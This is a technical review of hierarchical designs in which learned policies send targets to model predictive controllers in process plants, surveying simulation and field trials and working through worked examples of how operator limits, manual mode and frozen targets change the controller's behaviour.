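# Learned policies that set targets for model predictive control, and what happens when operators override part of the plant

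## How control layers, limits and operators fit together in a process plant

A process plant, such as an oil refinery or a chemical works, turns raw materials into products in a more or less continuous flow. Layers of controllers hold its temperatures, pressures, flows and compositions steady. Near the top of these layers, an engineer, an operator or an optimization program usually chooses the operating point, such as how much to produce, how hot to run and how pure to make the product. In some plants and many research designs, a learned optimizer, meaning a neural network or a policy produced by training, chooses it instead. The learned optimizer sends its choices as targets to a conventional controller that uses model predictive control (MPC). This controller repeatedly predicts the plant's behaviour with a model, solves an optimization problem under limits, and applies only the first move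 of the solution.

Operators can change those limits while the plant runs. An operator who distrusts a valve or is working around a fouled heat exchanger can restrict one variable and leave the rest of the system in closed loop, with the controllers still correcting the plant from its measurements. This is a partial override. MPC may make it safe, since it enforces the operator's limits whatever targets it receives from the layer above. But this may also hide a conflict in which the optimizer keeps setting targets that the operator has ruled out. Whether the override is safe and whether it hides such a conflict depend on what each layer computes, how often, and from what information.

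### The layers

*A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) describes the standard control hierarchy, based on commercial products on the market in 1999. The bottom layer consists of single-loop controllers, typically PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controllers. Each one reads one measurement, compares it with a setpoint and moves one valve, about once a second. MPC is the layer above. It runs about once a minute and adjusts many of these setpoints together. Above MPC, an economic optimizer for each unit of the plant runs about hourly, and a plant-wide optimizer runs about daily. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (Himmel, Matschek and colleagues, 2023) gives similar timescales, from seconds for the bottom layer to hours or a few days for economic decisions.

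The split works because the layers run at different speeds. MPC runs about sixty cycles between runs of an hourly optimizer, which gives it time to bring the plant to the optimizer's last operating point. The layers also use different models. *Modifier-Adaptation for Real-Time Optimal Periodic Operation* (Mirasierra and Limon, 2023) describes the optimizer's model as complex and global, and the controller's as simple, fast and local.

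Many plants lack some of these layers. Real-time optimizers are rare, manual control is still common, and MPC is concentrated in refining and petrochemicals, which made up at least 2,535 of the 4,542 applications Qin and Badgwell counted. Skogestad (2023) argues in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* that engineers can do much of the same job with selectors, cascades and other simple elements, using less information about the process.

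Where a plant does have MPC, the profit depends on where the targets are set. Qin and Badgwell cite the developers of one of the first MPC systems, in the 1970s, who argued that holding a temperature steadier earns little by itself, but is profitable because it lets the plant run closer to the temperature limit. A well-run plant therefore spends much of its time at its limits, often several at once. When one of those limits moves, the best operating point usually moves too.

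### Variables, gains and a small example plant

A manipulated variable is a quantity the controller may move, such as a flow or a valve position. A controlled variable is one it must hold at a target or within limits, such as a temperature or a purity. Disturbance variables, such as the temperature of the incoming feed, affect the plant, but the controller cannot change them. Real controllers have many of each. *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers* (Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues) describes one on the catalytic cracker at the Burnaby Refinery in British Columbia, with 64 controlled variables and 44 inputs (manipulated variables plus measured disturbances).

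The steady-state gain links them. It is how far a controlled variable eventually moves, once everything has settled, when one manipulated variable moves by one unit and the others stay put. Two manipulated and two controlled variables are enough for a working example:

y1 = 2u1 + u2 (production)

y2 = u1 + 2u2 (temperature)

Here u1 can range from 0 to 12 and u2 from 0 to 10, and the temperature y2 may not exceed 20. The numbers are illustrative and have no units. Suppose the optimizer requests a production of 25 at a temperature of 20. The only solution to the two equations is u1 = 10 and u2 = 5, which satisfies every limit and puts the temperature at its maximum. The plant could produce 28 at the same temperature with u1 = 12 and u2 = 4, but the target is 25, perhaps because the plant cannot sell more.

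Nobody knows the gains of a real plant exactly. Engineers usually estimate them with a plant test, stepping each manipulated variable 8 to 15 times and recording the response. Qin and Badgwell report that this can take 5 to 15 days of round-the-clock work. Most MPC models are linear fits around one operating point, and the plant changes as catalyst ages and heat exchangers foul. Plant-model mismatch is the difference between the plant's actual response and the response the controller's model predicts. The optimizer in the layer above has the same problem with its own model. Mirasierra and Limon point out that an optimizer with a mismatched model can pick an operating point that is not the best for the real plant and may even break a limit.

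### One MPC cycle

At the start of each cycle, the controller reads the current value of every variable, along with status flags that show whether the sensors work and whether the underlying loops or valves are free to move. According to Qin and Badgwell, it then predicts where the process is heading, determines where it should settle, and calculates how best to get it there.

Most products use a simple method to correct the model's predictions. They take the measured value of each controlled variable, subtract the value the model predicted for that moment, and add the difference, called the bias, to all future predictions. This assumes that whatever caused the error will stay constant. The method is crude and recovers slowly from some disturbances, but it removes lasting error in a stable process.

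Suppose the true effect of u2 on temperature in the example plant is 2.2, but the model uses 2. At u = (10, 5), the model predicts a temperature of 20 and the measured temperature is 21. The bias is 1, so the controller now needs u1 + 2u2 + 1 to be at most 20. It moves to about u = (10.33, 4.33), which keeps production at 25 and brings the real temperature to 19.87. If the plant settles between corrections, a few more bring it to about (10.29, 4.41), with production at 25 and the real temperature at 20, although the model is still wrong. Before the corrections took effect, the temperature was above its limit for a while.

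Next the controller works out which manipulated variables it can move. If the loop under a variable is at the end of its range, the controller can move that variable in one direction only. If someone has disabled the loop, the controller cannot move the variable at all and treats it as a measured disturbance. The controller also has to avoid combinations of demands that it could satisfy only with very large moves. This can happen when two neighbouring temperatures in a distillation column respond almost identically to every variable the controller can move. Some products drop such combinations from the problem, and others penalise large moves enough to prevent them.

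Then comes the target calculation, a small steady-state optimization that turns the requested targets into ones that are attainable, according to the model, within the current limits. Almost all the products in the survey repeat it every cycle, because a disturbance or an operator may have redefined the problem since the last one. One common form minimises the weighted squared distance from the request. With r1 and r2 for the requested values, w1 and w2 for the weights and b1 and b2 for the biases, the example plant's version is:

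minimise w1(y1 − r1)² + w2(y2 − r2)²

subject to y1 = 2u1 + u2 + b1, y2 = u1 + 2u2 + b2, 0 ≤ u1 ≤ 12, 0 ≤ u2 ≤ 10 and y2 ≤ 20.

With r = (25, 20) and no bias, the answer is u = (10, 5), at a distance of zero. The weights don't affect this answer because they matter only when the limits make the request unreachable.

Other packages minimise cost. Elnawawi and colleagues write this version as a linear program that chooses a change in each manipulated variable to minimise the sum of every change times its cost. Each controlled variable changes by the sum of each gain times the matching move, and no variable may pass its limit. A linear program has its solution at a corner of the permitted region. If extra production earns money and nothing else counts, the example plant goes to the corner at u = (12, 4) and makes 28 instead of 25. The best corner can jump when noise or mismatch shifts the boundaries,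 which is one reason to prefer the squared form.

Whichever form they use, the products treat limits on manipulated variables as hard. Several allow soft limits on controlled variables, which can be broken at a penalty, because after a large disturbance there may be no permitted move that keeps every controlled variable within its bounds.

The target calculation sets only the steady state the plant should reach. A separate dynamic optimization plans a sequence of moves in the manipulated variables to get there. Its objective adds up penalties for the gap between the predicted controlled variables and their desired path, for breaches of soft limits, for the gap between the manipulated variables and their steady-state targets, and for the size of the moves. The plan must obey the dynamic model and the limits on the manipulated variables, including how fast each may change. The controller sends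 the first move to the single loops, discards the rest of the plan, and a minute later plans again from fresh measurements.

### Where operators act

Qin and Badgwell list the aims of an MPC controller in order of importance, with preventing limit violations first, ahead of reaching the targets. A limit that an operator enters therefore takes priority over the optimizer's targets, at least as far as the controller can enforce it.

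Moving a limit is also the least disruptive way to intervene. An operator can hold a variable nearly constant, without switching anything off, by moving its upper and lower limits close together. Plant staff call this clamping. According to Elnawawi and colleagues, operators usually clamp a variable because of faulty instruments or local operating conditions, and conditions may take days or weeks to return to normal.

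In manual mode, the operator takes a single-loop controller out of automatic and sets the valve by hand, so MPC can no longer adjust that manipulated variable. Operators can also disable a controlled variable, and MPC then stops controlling it. They can also turn off the whole MPC layer and run the plant on its single loops. According to Elnawawi and colleagues, designers deliberately keep this option so that operators can return the plant to safe operation if the controller behaves erratically.

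### What sits above MPC, and why one might replace it

Conventional real-time optimization repeats a cycle. The program waits until the plant has settled, adjusts the parameters of a detailed steady-state model to fit the measurements, solves for the most profitable steady state, and sends the result down as targets. *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima* (Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings, 2026) describes three drawbacks: waiting for the plant to settle delays the optimization, the methods for detecting a steady state are fragile, and a model built on conservation laws and thermodynamics is expensive to develop and maintain. Himmel and colleagues note that a trained function can supply the setpoints instead of the optimizer. Such a function can respond before the plant has settled, and evaluating it takes very little computation.

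Newer versions of real-time optimization don't have to wait for the plant to settle, because they update the model from measurements taken during transients. Where disturbances are slow compared with the plant's settling time, Dake and colleagues regard the steady-state method as the better choice because it takes less computation. In *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) base the choice of method on timing. If prices change much more slowly than the plant responds, choosing targets is a series of separate optimization problems, and simpler methods are enough. When electricity prices or demand shift about as fast as the plant does, the target chosen now affects what is possible later, and they consider full reinforcement learning necessary.

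Reinforcement learning trains a decision rule, called a policy, by trial and error, often in a simulator. The policy, usually a neural network, maps states to actions. The state is the information that describes the plant at a given moment, such as its temperatures and concentrations. The action is what the policy chooses, which for a learned optimizer is the set of targets. Each action is followed by a number called the reward, such as the profit over the past hour (Bloor and colleagues use the negative of the reward, a cost). Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over time, not just the next reward. The standard mathematical framework, the Markov decision process, assumes that the state contains all the information relevant to what happens next. If some of it is missing, the policy has only partial information.

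Zhuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a reactor with a randomly varying feed temperature and rewarded a steady concentration and a small valve opening. Their learned rule, which acted through a simple loop controller rather than MPC, scored −0.84 on average. The real-time optimization baseline, a single fixed setpoint computed for a feed temperature of 65.4 °C, scored −3.23. A neural network that the team fitted to steady-state optima, without reinforcement learning, scored −0.90, so most of the improvement seems to have come from responding to the disturbance at all.

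A model learned from data can also fit the measurements well and still lead an optimizer to a poor operating point. Dake and colleagues trained two neural-network models on data from a simulated vinyl acetate plant, one with the known mass balances built in and one without. Both reproduced the measurements accurately, but they had many false optima where the plant had a single best operating point. In the worst cases, following these false optima lost close to 30% of the profit with the mass balances and over 50% without. The study used learned models inside an ordinary optimizer, not learned policies, but a policy trained against such a model would probably pick up the same false optima and pass them to MPC as ordinary targets.

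## How a learned policy gives targets to MPC, and what trials have shown

A learned policy above MPC is a function, π, that takes in the plant's state x and returns a target r. The MPC is another function, ψ, that takes in the state and the target and returns the move u. Chaining them gives the whole design:

r = π(x)

u = ψ(x, r) = ψ(x, π(x))

*Hierarchical RL-MPC for Demand Response Scheduling* (Bloor, Del Rio Chanona and Tsay, 2025) defines it this way, except that the move depends on the state one time step earlier. π is a neural network, while evaluating ψ means running a full MPC cycle, including its limits. If an operator lowered the temperature limit in the example plant to 18, the policy could still set a target of 25 for production at a temperature of 20, but the MPC would stop short of it.

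### Other ways to combine a network with MPC

Several other designs also combine a neural network with an MPC, and they are easy to confuse. The important difference for an operator is which component determines the final value of u. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) surveys the combinations and calls the design above hierarchical. The network runs first, and its output enters the MPC problem as a fixed number, so even a highly nonlinear network doesn't make the optimization harder to solve.

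A direct policy maps the state to the manipulated variables, u = π(x), without MPC. It has to learn both what the plant should make and which valve positions will make it. If it chooses u = (12, 5) in the example plant, no later step checks the move, so the temperature settles at 22, two above the limit.

A safety filter adds that step by using an MPC to replace the policy's proposed move with the closest one permitted under the MPC's model. For (12, 5), the closest permitted steady state is (11.6, 4.2), which brings the temperature to exactly 20 and production to 27.4. The filter measures closeness in valve positions and has no production target, so it doesn't hold production at any particular value.

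In a parallel design, the MPC solves its usual problem while a network computes a correction, and the plant receives the sum. Suppose the MPC's answer is (10, 5) and the network adds (0.5, 0.2). The plant receives (10.5, 5.2), and the temperature settles at 20.9, which is above a limit that the MPC's answer alone would have met. Reiter and colleagues identify this kind of violation as the drawback of the design.

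The network can also sit inside the optimization, for instance as the MPC's model of the plant. The solver must then evaluate the network repeatedly while it searches for a move, which can make the problem slow and hard to solve. *Improving greenhouse fruit-production control by integrating reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a related controller, in which a one-hour MPC compares its own plan with the trajectory that a learned policy would follow. The combination scored 0.196 and the policy alone scored 0.194, so the MPC added very little in that test.

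In the hierarchical design, the network can set the weights in the MPC's objective or the MPC's limits instead of a target. *Efficient Learning of Differentiable MPC Policies on the GPU via Smoothed ADMM* (2026) trains a network that recomputes the MPC's parameters from each new state. The survey by Bloor and colleagues describes a system in which the learned part keeps updating the MPC's process model as a catalyst loses activity.

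These choices affect an operator's restriction differently. Setting a target doesn't change the limits. The weight on a soft limit determines how readily the MPC breaks it, so a network that lowers the weight weakens the limit without changing its value. A network that sets limits can set the same ones as the operator, so someone has to decide which value the MPC uses. Reiter and colleagues warn that a controller loses explainability and safety when learning can freely change its model or limits.

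In *LLM-Based Hierarchical Coordinated Control with Continuation-Aware Policy Learning* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a language model chooses an operating mode for each part of a system, such as more aggressive or more conservative. A mode is coarser than a target, and a fixed mapping turns the modes into thresholds, weights or priorities for the controllers underneath.

Learned components have similarly varied roles in building control. In *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026) distinguish those that tune an existing loop, replace it, work together with an MPC, or supply setpoints and schedules. They object to the habit of treating reinforcement learning as the natural successor to older controllers, and want designers to justify the role they give it.

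### Training with the MPC running, or adding it later

A designer can train the policy with the MPC running underneath, or train the policy alone and connect the two afterwards.

In a typical training step, the policy reads the state and sends the MPC a target, with random noise added so that it tries different values. The MPC solves its optimization problem and moves the simulated plant, and the training program computes the reward. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the total future reward from sending a target in a particular state. The program adjusts the policy towards targets for which the critic predicts more reward.

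The learning algorithm treats the MPC as part of the plant. Reiter and colleagues point out that the algorithm doesn't see the MPC's moves, because its critic scores only the parameters that go into the MPC. The algorithm therefore needs no access to the solver's internals, but it must learn by sampling how the reward depends on each of the network's outputs. This takes many samples if the network sets dozens of MPC parameters, and few if it sets one or two targets. Noise on a target is also fairly harmless, because the MPC applies its limits to whatever target results, whereas noise on the MPC's output can push the plant past a limit.

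The alternative is to differentiate through the MPC, which means calculating how much its move would change if a parameter changed slightly, and training the network with that slope. *Efficient Learning of Differentiable MPC Policies on the GPU via Smoothed ADMM* does this, and adds its exploration noise to the MPC's output.

Treating the MPC as part of the plant probably reduces performance only slightly, though the direct evidence comes from road traffic, with the MPC above the learned policy rather than below it. *Composite-Gradient Learning for Shared Control Authority* (Önür, Dabiri and De Schutter, 2026) tests a slow MPC above a fast learned policy in simulated freeway networks. In one illustration, the MPC routes vehicles towards an on-ramp and the policy meters them onto the freeway. The paper's training method accounts for how the MPC reacts to the policy. It found better policies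 in some training runs when the two layers affected each other strongly, but the average gain was modest, and the method made little difference when the interaction was weak.

A policy trained without an MPC learns what happens when its outputs reach the plant unchanged. Reiter and colleagues note that one cannot expect such a policy to be optimal once an MPC alters those outputs, and that this includes cases where the MPC is a safety filter added after training. They also doubt that adding a filter is always worthwhile, since if an engineer already has an MPC robust enough to act as the filter, training that MPC directly may be as effective. Training the policy with the MPC running avoids the mismatch, but only while the MPC and its limits stay as they were during training.

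### The air-separation study

Most experience with learned targets comes from outside the process industries. Reiter and colleagues list eleven hierarchical designs in which the MPC is part of training. Ten control vehicles, drones or robots, and one controls an evaporation process. That makes the study by Bloor and colleagues useful, because it compares a learned policy with and without an MPC on a simulated chemical plant.

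An air separation unit cools air until it liquefies and distils it into products such as nitrogen and oxygen. These units use about 2.55% of the electricity consumed by US manufacturing, according to a 2016 figure cited in the study. The products can be stored as liquid, so a plant can produce more when electricity is cheap and draw on its tank when electricity is expensive. The policy had to learn when to produce more and when to draw on the tank.

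The simulated plant, a public benchmark, has a single distillation column that makes nitrogen. A fixed rule sends any production above customer demand to the tank, and stored liquid covers any shortfall. The team trained two policies with the same algorithm and the same 17 inputs: the product's impurity, the temperature difference in the unit that serves as both reboiler and condenser, the amount in the tank, the flow into the tank, the electricity price for each of the next 12 hours, and the time of day. The price forecast was always perfect. The inputs did not include the limits.

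The direct policy set four quantities: the air flow through the main compressor, the share of air going to a turbine, a split at the top of the column, and the drain flow from the reboiler. The layered policy set only a target for the product flow. A linear MPC calculated the control moves and held the other three controlled variables near their usual values.

Both policies used the same kind of reward, the negative of the electricity cost with penalties for breaking limits. Impurity could not exceed 1,500 parts per million, the temperature difference had to stay between 2 and 5 kelvin, and the tank had to hold between 864,000 and 3,456,000 moles. The tank also had to be back at 1,728,000 moles at the end of the day.

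Each policy trained for 10,000 steps of 15 minutes, or about 104 simulated days. The layered policy reached a good result after roughly 4,000 steps (about 42 days), and the direct policy after nearly 7,000 (about 73 days). That is too long for either to have realistically learned from scratch on a working plant.

The team then ran the best version of each policy through a day. Both shifted production towards cheaper hours. The layered policy built up stock during the first ten hours, before prices rose. The direct policy kept its power use between 0.300 and 0.330 megawatts over the same period, despite fairly favourable prices, and made large changes later. At hour 20, the direct policy let the temperature difference fall below the lower limit. The layered policy stayed within that limit, and both kept the nitrogen pure enough. Neither returned the tank to its required level, though the layered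 policy came much closer. Bloor and colleagues describe the two policies' economic performance as comparable.

They credit the MPC's explicit handling of limits for the difference at hour 20, which is plausible. The storage result suggests a limit to this benefit. The final tank level depends on production over the whole day, which the policy controlled through its targets, and the policy's only incentive to meet the storage requirement was a penalty in the reward. An MPC that follows each target cannot correct a day of targets that add up to the wrong total. The team calls the storage requirement artificial, since over several days it might be better to finish one of them with a fuller or emptier tank.

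The layered policy may have learned faster because it had one output to learn instead of four, because the MPC kept it away from bad operating regions, or both. The study changed both at once, so its results don't show how much each contributed. A third policy that sent the same single target to ordinary PID loops would have helped separate the two effects.

The larger weakness is that the study used only one day of prices. The time of day therefore determines the price, so a network could do well by learning something close to a timetable. The study does show that a policy can learn to set targets for an MPC on this plant, with fewer samples than a direct policy needs. It does not show how well the policy would work with a different price curve, a wrong forecast or a tank that starts half as full, and Bloor and colleagues leave varied prices and starting levels to future work. One broken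 limit, at hour 20 of one run, is also too little evidence to judge how often either design would break limits. The survey by Bloor and colleagues nevertheless describes the MPC in a hierarchical design from the same group as ensuring robust constraint satisfaction, which is more than this experiment can support.

### Other simulated trials

The best comparison of failure rates comes from a simulated pursuit game in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Low-Level MPC for Multi-Agent Control* (Studt and Schildbach, 2025), in which two predators chased three faster prey in a circular arena. One version of the learned policy sent each predator's MPC a target point near a chosen prey. Another set the predators' accelerations directly. A third also set accelerations but passed them through an MPC safety filter, including during training.

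The target-setting policy needed an average of 2.288 million training steps across three arena layouts to reach 80% of its final reward, compared with 4.039 million for the filtered policy and 7.125 million for the direct one. In the hardest layout, which had obstacles and ended an episode at any collision, the team tested each policy for 1,000 episodes. The direct policy collided in 986 of them, and the other two policies collided in 6 each.

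Both MPC versions used the same safety distances and were equally safe, so the safety seems to have come from having an MPC in the loop, not from giving it targets. The remaining collisions may have occurred because the safety distances were soft limits. The target-setting policy was faster, catching all the prey in about 75 steps on average, compared with 145 with the filter. Part of that advantage may come from the designers confining its targets to a 10-metre circle around a prey, which built some knowledge of the task into the policy.

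In a study by He and colleagues, a learned policy chose operating modes for a simulated virtual power plant, a group of solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles and air-conditioning systems that one operator runs together. The policy chose modes every 30 minutes, and an optimizer computed the actions every 5 minutes. The team trained the policies in a simple simulator and tested them in a more realistic one. Compared with an MPC with fixed settings, a fine-tuned language model cut operating costs by 4.37%, a small reinforcement-learning network choosing from the same modes cut them by 1.92%, and a direct policy raised them by 10.66%. Moving from the simple simulator to the more realistic one raised costs by 11.94% for the direct policy, 9.23% for the small network and 5.62% for the language model. He and colleagues also tried the method on freeway ramps, where it raised traffic throughput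 by 6.62% over a conventional feedback controller, but the lower layer there used simple switching rules instead of an MPC.

Learned targets can also make a good MPC worse. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) had an open-weight language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, send two composition targets every five minutes to a linear MPC on a simulated 40-stage distillation column. The language model worked from a prompt and had no training on the column. When the column had to reach new targets far from its normal operating point, where the MPC's linear model fits poorly, the accumulated error with the language model was at most about 36% of the error with the MPC alone (the upper end of the confidence interval). When the column only had to hold its targets against a disturbance, the error was about ten times larger with the language model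 than without it.

That second result makes sense because a disturbance does not usually change the right purity target, and the MPC can already return purity to that target. Moving the target mostly creates a new error for the MPC to correct. A second model, Nemotron-3-Super, also did badly at rejecting disturbances. Its results on new targets were less clear because they came only from the runs that finished.

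Rosenthal also tested a check on the targets. Before each new target took effect, a program simulated the column 30 minutes ahead and compared the result with nine fixed limits. If the simulated column broke a limit, the program kept the last accepted target. The check limited a failure in which the language model drifted away from the required purity and stayed there. In an early round of tests, the largest accumulated error at one operating point fell from 11.46 to 0.774. Adding one line to the prompt reduced the share of runs that drifted from six in ten to none.

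But in a later set of 250 test cases, 534 of the program's 590 interventions happened where the required purity was exactly at a safety limit. There the check interfered even with well-behaved operation. A profitable plant usually runs at its limits, so such a check would probably intervene often where the plant earns most. Rosenthal concludes that engineers have to design the specification, the limits and the rule for accepting targets together.

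Some researchers remove the conventional MPC and train both layers. *Enhancing hierarchical learning of real-time optimization and model predictive control* (2025) tests this in two chemical case studies, where one learned policy chooses steady-state setpoints and another replaces the controller. This avoids solving an optimization problem repeatedly, but it also removes the explicit problem in which an operator could enter a new limit.

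### Field tests and refineries

Independent tests on real equipment are few, and the two most relevant ones did not use a policy to set targets for a conventional MPC. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), each method chose the indoor temperature setpoint for a residential heat pump, and the heat pump's own controller handled the remaining control. The learned controller reduced energy use by about 20.9%, comparable to the MPC's reduction. Learned targets can therefore work on real hardware, although the paper describes separating the two layers of control as generally suboptimal.

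*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) reports a less successful trial, in which the controller ran a real industrial energy system for three days. It performed worse than in simulation, even though the simulator had been calibrated. It left one of the combined heat and power units off throughout, repeatedly switched a storage unit between charging and discharging, and deviated further from the required energy supply than the rule-based controller used for comparison. Three days is a short trial, but the result is a reason not to treat percentages from simulation as forecasts of real performance.

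Refineries run learned target-setting in closed loop, and nearly all the public information about it comes from one company, Imubit, and its customers. Tan (2026), writing for Imubit in *AI optimisation in closed-loop control*, describes how engineers train a neural network on years of plant history to simulate a process unit, then train a reinforcement-learning controller on that simulation. Once installed, the controller issues new setpoints every few minutes. Tan argues that this method is useful because linear MPC models miss slow or nonlinear effects.

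In a company case study, Imubit says the system writes targets to the plant's existing advanced process control (APC, the industry's name for MPC and similar layers) or to its distributed control system (DCS, which runs the individual loops). The system works within limits that plant engineers set, and operators can switch it on or off. Buenemann, who works for Imubit, adds in *What the AFPM white paper says about adopting AI-based APC* that operators can take over at any time. The industry white paper in the title also had an Imubit co-author.

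Imubit's *AI Process Optimization* says an existing APC is preferred but not required. If the learned controller writes directly to the DCS, there may be no MPC beneath it to enforce an operator's limit, and in that case the learned controller has to respect the limit itself. An article in the trade magazine PTQ (2025) counts more than 90 applications of the technology in refining but doesn't separate those that sit above an MPC from those that don't. The count therefore shows that refineries are willing to let a learned controller act on a plant, but not how common the design in this section is.

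The same article, by an engineer at the Big West refinery in Utah and a manager at Imubit, gives results from the refinery. Big West began with a debutaniser, a column downstream of its catalytic cracker that was too small and often flooded. The learned controller adjusted the heat going into the bottom of the column and the temperature of the liquid returning to the top. PTQ reports a 2% increase in throughput but gives no comparison period or margin of error.

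On another column, the refinery had been keeping the diesel's flash point, the temperature at which its vapour can ignite, 5 to 10 °F above the required minimum as a safety margin. After the installation, the margin shrank by about 4 to 5 °F. According to PTQ, the project also gave operators a good live estimate of the flash point, and the operations team then lowered the target step by step. Some of the gain therefore came from better measurement and from people changing the target, and might have been possible with an ordinary controller.

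These are company figures from projects that went well. They are believable, and 2% is a modest claim, but no independent evaluation of such a deployment seems to be public.

### Did any trial change the operator's limits?

None of these trials reports what happened when an operator changed a limit during operation. The air-separation study kept its limits fixed, and Rosenthal's nine limits also stayed the same. Rosenthal and colleagues did test unfamiliar operating patterns, larger forecast errors and a second simulator, but none of these is a restriction imposed by a person.

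Studt and Schildbach came slightly closer to testing an override below the policy. They trained the policy with target points up to 10 metres from a prey, then varied that radius at random between 5 and 15 metres. The average capture took 78.61 steps instead of 75.25, and there were five collisions in 1,000 episodes. But the radius determines how the policy's output becomes a target, and the MPC's own limits stayed the same. They therefore showed that the policy tolerates a change in its own range, but did not test an override below it.

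In the refineries, limits must change all the time. Big West trained its operators to set constraints and targets for the learned controller, and PTQ reports that they began to ask what a unit could do if a valve that constantly limited it could pass more flow. The refinery also used an offline copy of the controller to rehearse upsets, including cooling failures and restrictions on the reflux, the liquid returned to the top of a column. A reflux restriction is very close to a partial override, but the rehearsals were for training people. PTQ describes how engaged the operators were and gives no measurements of the controller's behavior.

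## What a partial override changes, and which layer knows about it

An override can mean changing a limit, taking a variable away from the MPC, replacing one of its targets, or disconnecting the learned optimizer. These actions change different parts of the MPC's problem and leave the optimizer with different information. A tighter limit on one manipulated variable is the easiest case to follow because the calculation takes only a few lines.

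### One tighter limit

The example plant is running at u = (10, 5), with production at its target of 25 and the temperature at its limit of 20. Suppose u1 is the flow through a pump that has started to vibrate, and the operator lowers the maximum for u1 from 12 to 7. The learned optimizer's targets stay at (25, 20).

On its next cycle, the MPC reads the new limit and repeats the target calculation, which here weights the two squared distances equally. The gains are unchanged (y1 = 2u1 + u2 and y2 = u1 + 2u2), but u1 can no longer exceed 7.

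Only u1 = 10 and u2 = 5 would give (25, 20), so this is now an unreachable target, meaning that no permitted combination of manipulated variables can hold it at steady state. If u1 fell to 7 and u2 stayed at 5, the plant would make 19 at a temperature of 17. Raising u2 brings both figures closer to their targets until u2 reaches 6.5, where the temperature is back at its limit. Lowering u1 further would make room for more u2, but the exchange loses production. The MPC therefore settles at:

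u = (7, 6.5)

y = (20.5, 20)

The operator's limit and the temperature limit both hold, and production falls by 4.5. The MPC also raises u2 by 1.5, although nobody requested this change. Without it, production would have fallen by 6.

Lowering the limit from 12 to 10 doesn't reduce production, because u1 was already at 10. Below 10, each unit cut from the limit reduces production by 1.5 units. If the objective is production, 1.5 is the limit's shadow price, the improvement in the objective per unit by which a binding limit is relaxed. Raising the temperature limit by one unit would increase production by only 0.5 units.

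A limit on one variable can reverse the direction in which another moves. Suppose the MPC maximises production instead of tracking a target. From u = (10, 5) it would normally move to (12, 4), which lowers u2, but with the pump limit it moves to (7, 6.5), which raises u2. Elnawawi and colleagues give a small example in which clamping a controlled variable flips the best move for a manipulated variable. They note that in a refinery this could cut the feed rate or raise steam use, which the staff may not want.

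Such side effects are harder to foresee in a controller with dozens of variables. Siang and O'Connor (2025), in *Explainable LP-MPC*, note that when the target calculation is a linear program, even a minor change to one limit can alter which limits bind and thus change the whole control strategy. They also state that, at the solution, the number of manipulated variables that are free to move equals the number of controlled variables at a limit. In the example plant, u2 is free and the temperature is at its limit. If the operator also clamped u2 and held u1 at exactly 7, the MPC would have no manipulated variable left to control the temperature.

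The side effects can look like a malfunction. Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues (2015), in *Model Predictive Control in Industry*, give an example from a paper machine, where two steam pressures control the paper's moisture at two points. A disturbance pushes both moisture readings off target. With two separate loops, the first reading returns to target, while the second steam pressure reaches its maximum and the second reading stays off target. An MPC lets the first reading fall below its target because that brings the second closer to its own. Forbes and colleagues expect many operators, especially those used to single loops, to conclude that the controller has overreacted.

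### Six acts that operators might call an override

The table compares this kind of limit with five other actions. It assumes that the learned optimizer receives plant measurements but not the MPC's limits or settings.

| Operator's act | Change in the MPC's problem | What reaches the learned optimizer | What stays automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tightens a limit on a manipulated variable | The variable has a smaller range | Only the effect on the plant | Every variable, including the restricted one within its new range |
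| Tightens a limit on a controlled variable | Fewer steady states are permitted | Only the effect on the plant | Every manipulated variable |
| Puts a manipulated variable in manual | The variable becomes a measured disturbance | Only the effect on the plant | The other manipulated variables |
| Drops a controlled variable | Its target and limits leave the problem | Only the effect on the plant; any target for that variable stops working | Control of the remaining variables |
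| Freezes one target | The operator's number replaces the optimizer's; the limits stay the same | Only the effect on the plant, unless software returns the target in use | The MPC and the optimizer's other targets |
| Switches off the learned optimizer alone | Targets come from another source; the limits stay the same | Nothing it can act on until someone switches it back on | The whole MPC |

A tighter limit on a controlled variable can reduce production much less than one on a manipulated variable. If the pump is healthy and the operator lowers the temperature limit from 20 to 18, the MPC moves to about u = (10.67, 3.67). Production stays at 25 because u1 can still rise, and only the temperature misses its target. With the pump limit also in place, the same change lowers production from 20.5 to 19.5. The effect of an override therefore depends on the other limits in force, including any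 left by an earlier shift.

Manual mode looks similar to a limit until the targets change. If the operator puts u1 in manual at 7, the plant settles at the same (20.5, 20) as before. Suppose demand then drops and the optimizer lowers its targets to a production of 16 and a temperature of 14, which requires u = (6, 4). With an upper limit of 7 on u1, the MPC can reach both targets. With u1 in manual, it can adjust only u2, and with equal weights it settles at a production of 17.2 and a temperature of 13.4. Setting both the upper and lower limits on u1 to 7 would give the same result as manual mode. An operator who only wants to protect the pump from high flow does better with just the upper limit.

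Dropping a controlled variable removes its limits from the MPC's problem, so the MPC can move the plant into states those limits used to rule out. Suppose the operator has cut u1 to 7 and then drops the temperature from the controller because the thermometer has become unreliable. Production is still below its target of 25, and with no temperature limit to stop it, the MPC raises u2 to its maximum of 10. The plant then makes 24 at a temperature of 27.

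Qin and Badgwell report that two widely used MPC packages, DMC-plus and RMPCT, distinguish critical controlled variables from non-critical ones. If the measurement of a non-critical variable fails, both packages keep running for a time using the model's prediction. If the measurement of a critical variable fails, both turn off immediately. The operator then has only the single loops to work with, so a partial override is no longer possible.

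Freezing a target does not change any limits, so it gives weaker protection than it may seem to. Suppose the operator wants to keep the pump flow u1 at or below 7, but fixes the production target at 20 instead of limiting the pump. While the optimizer keeps sending a temperature target of 20, the MPC settles at u1 = 6.67, which is below the intended maximum. If the optimizer later lowers the temperature target to 16, the MPC reaches it with u = (8, 4). Production is still exactly 20, but the pump flow is now above 7.

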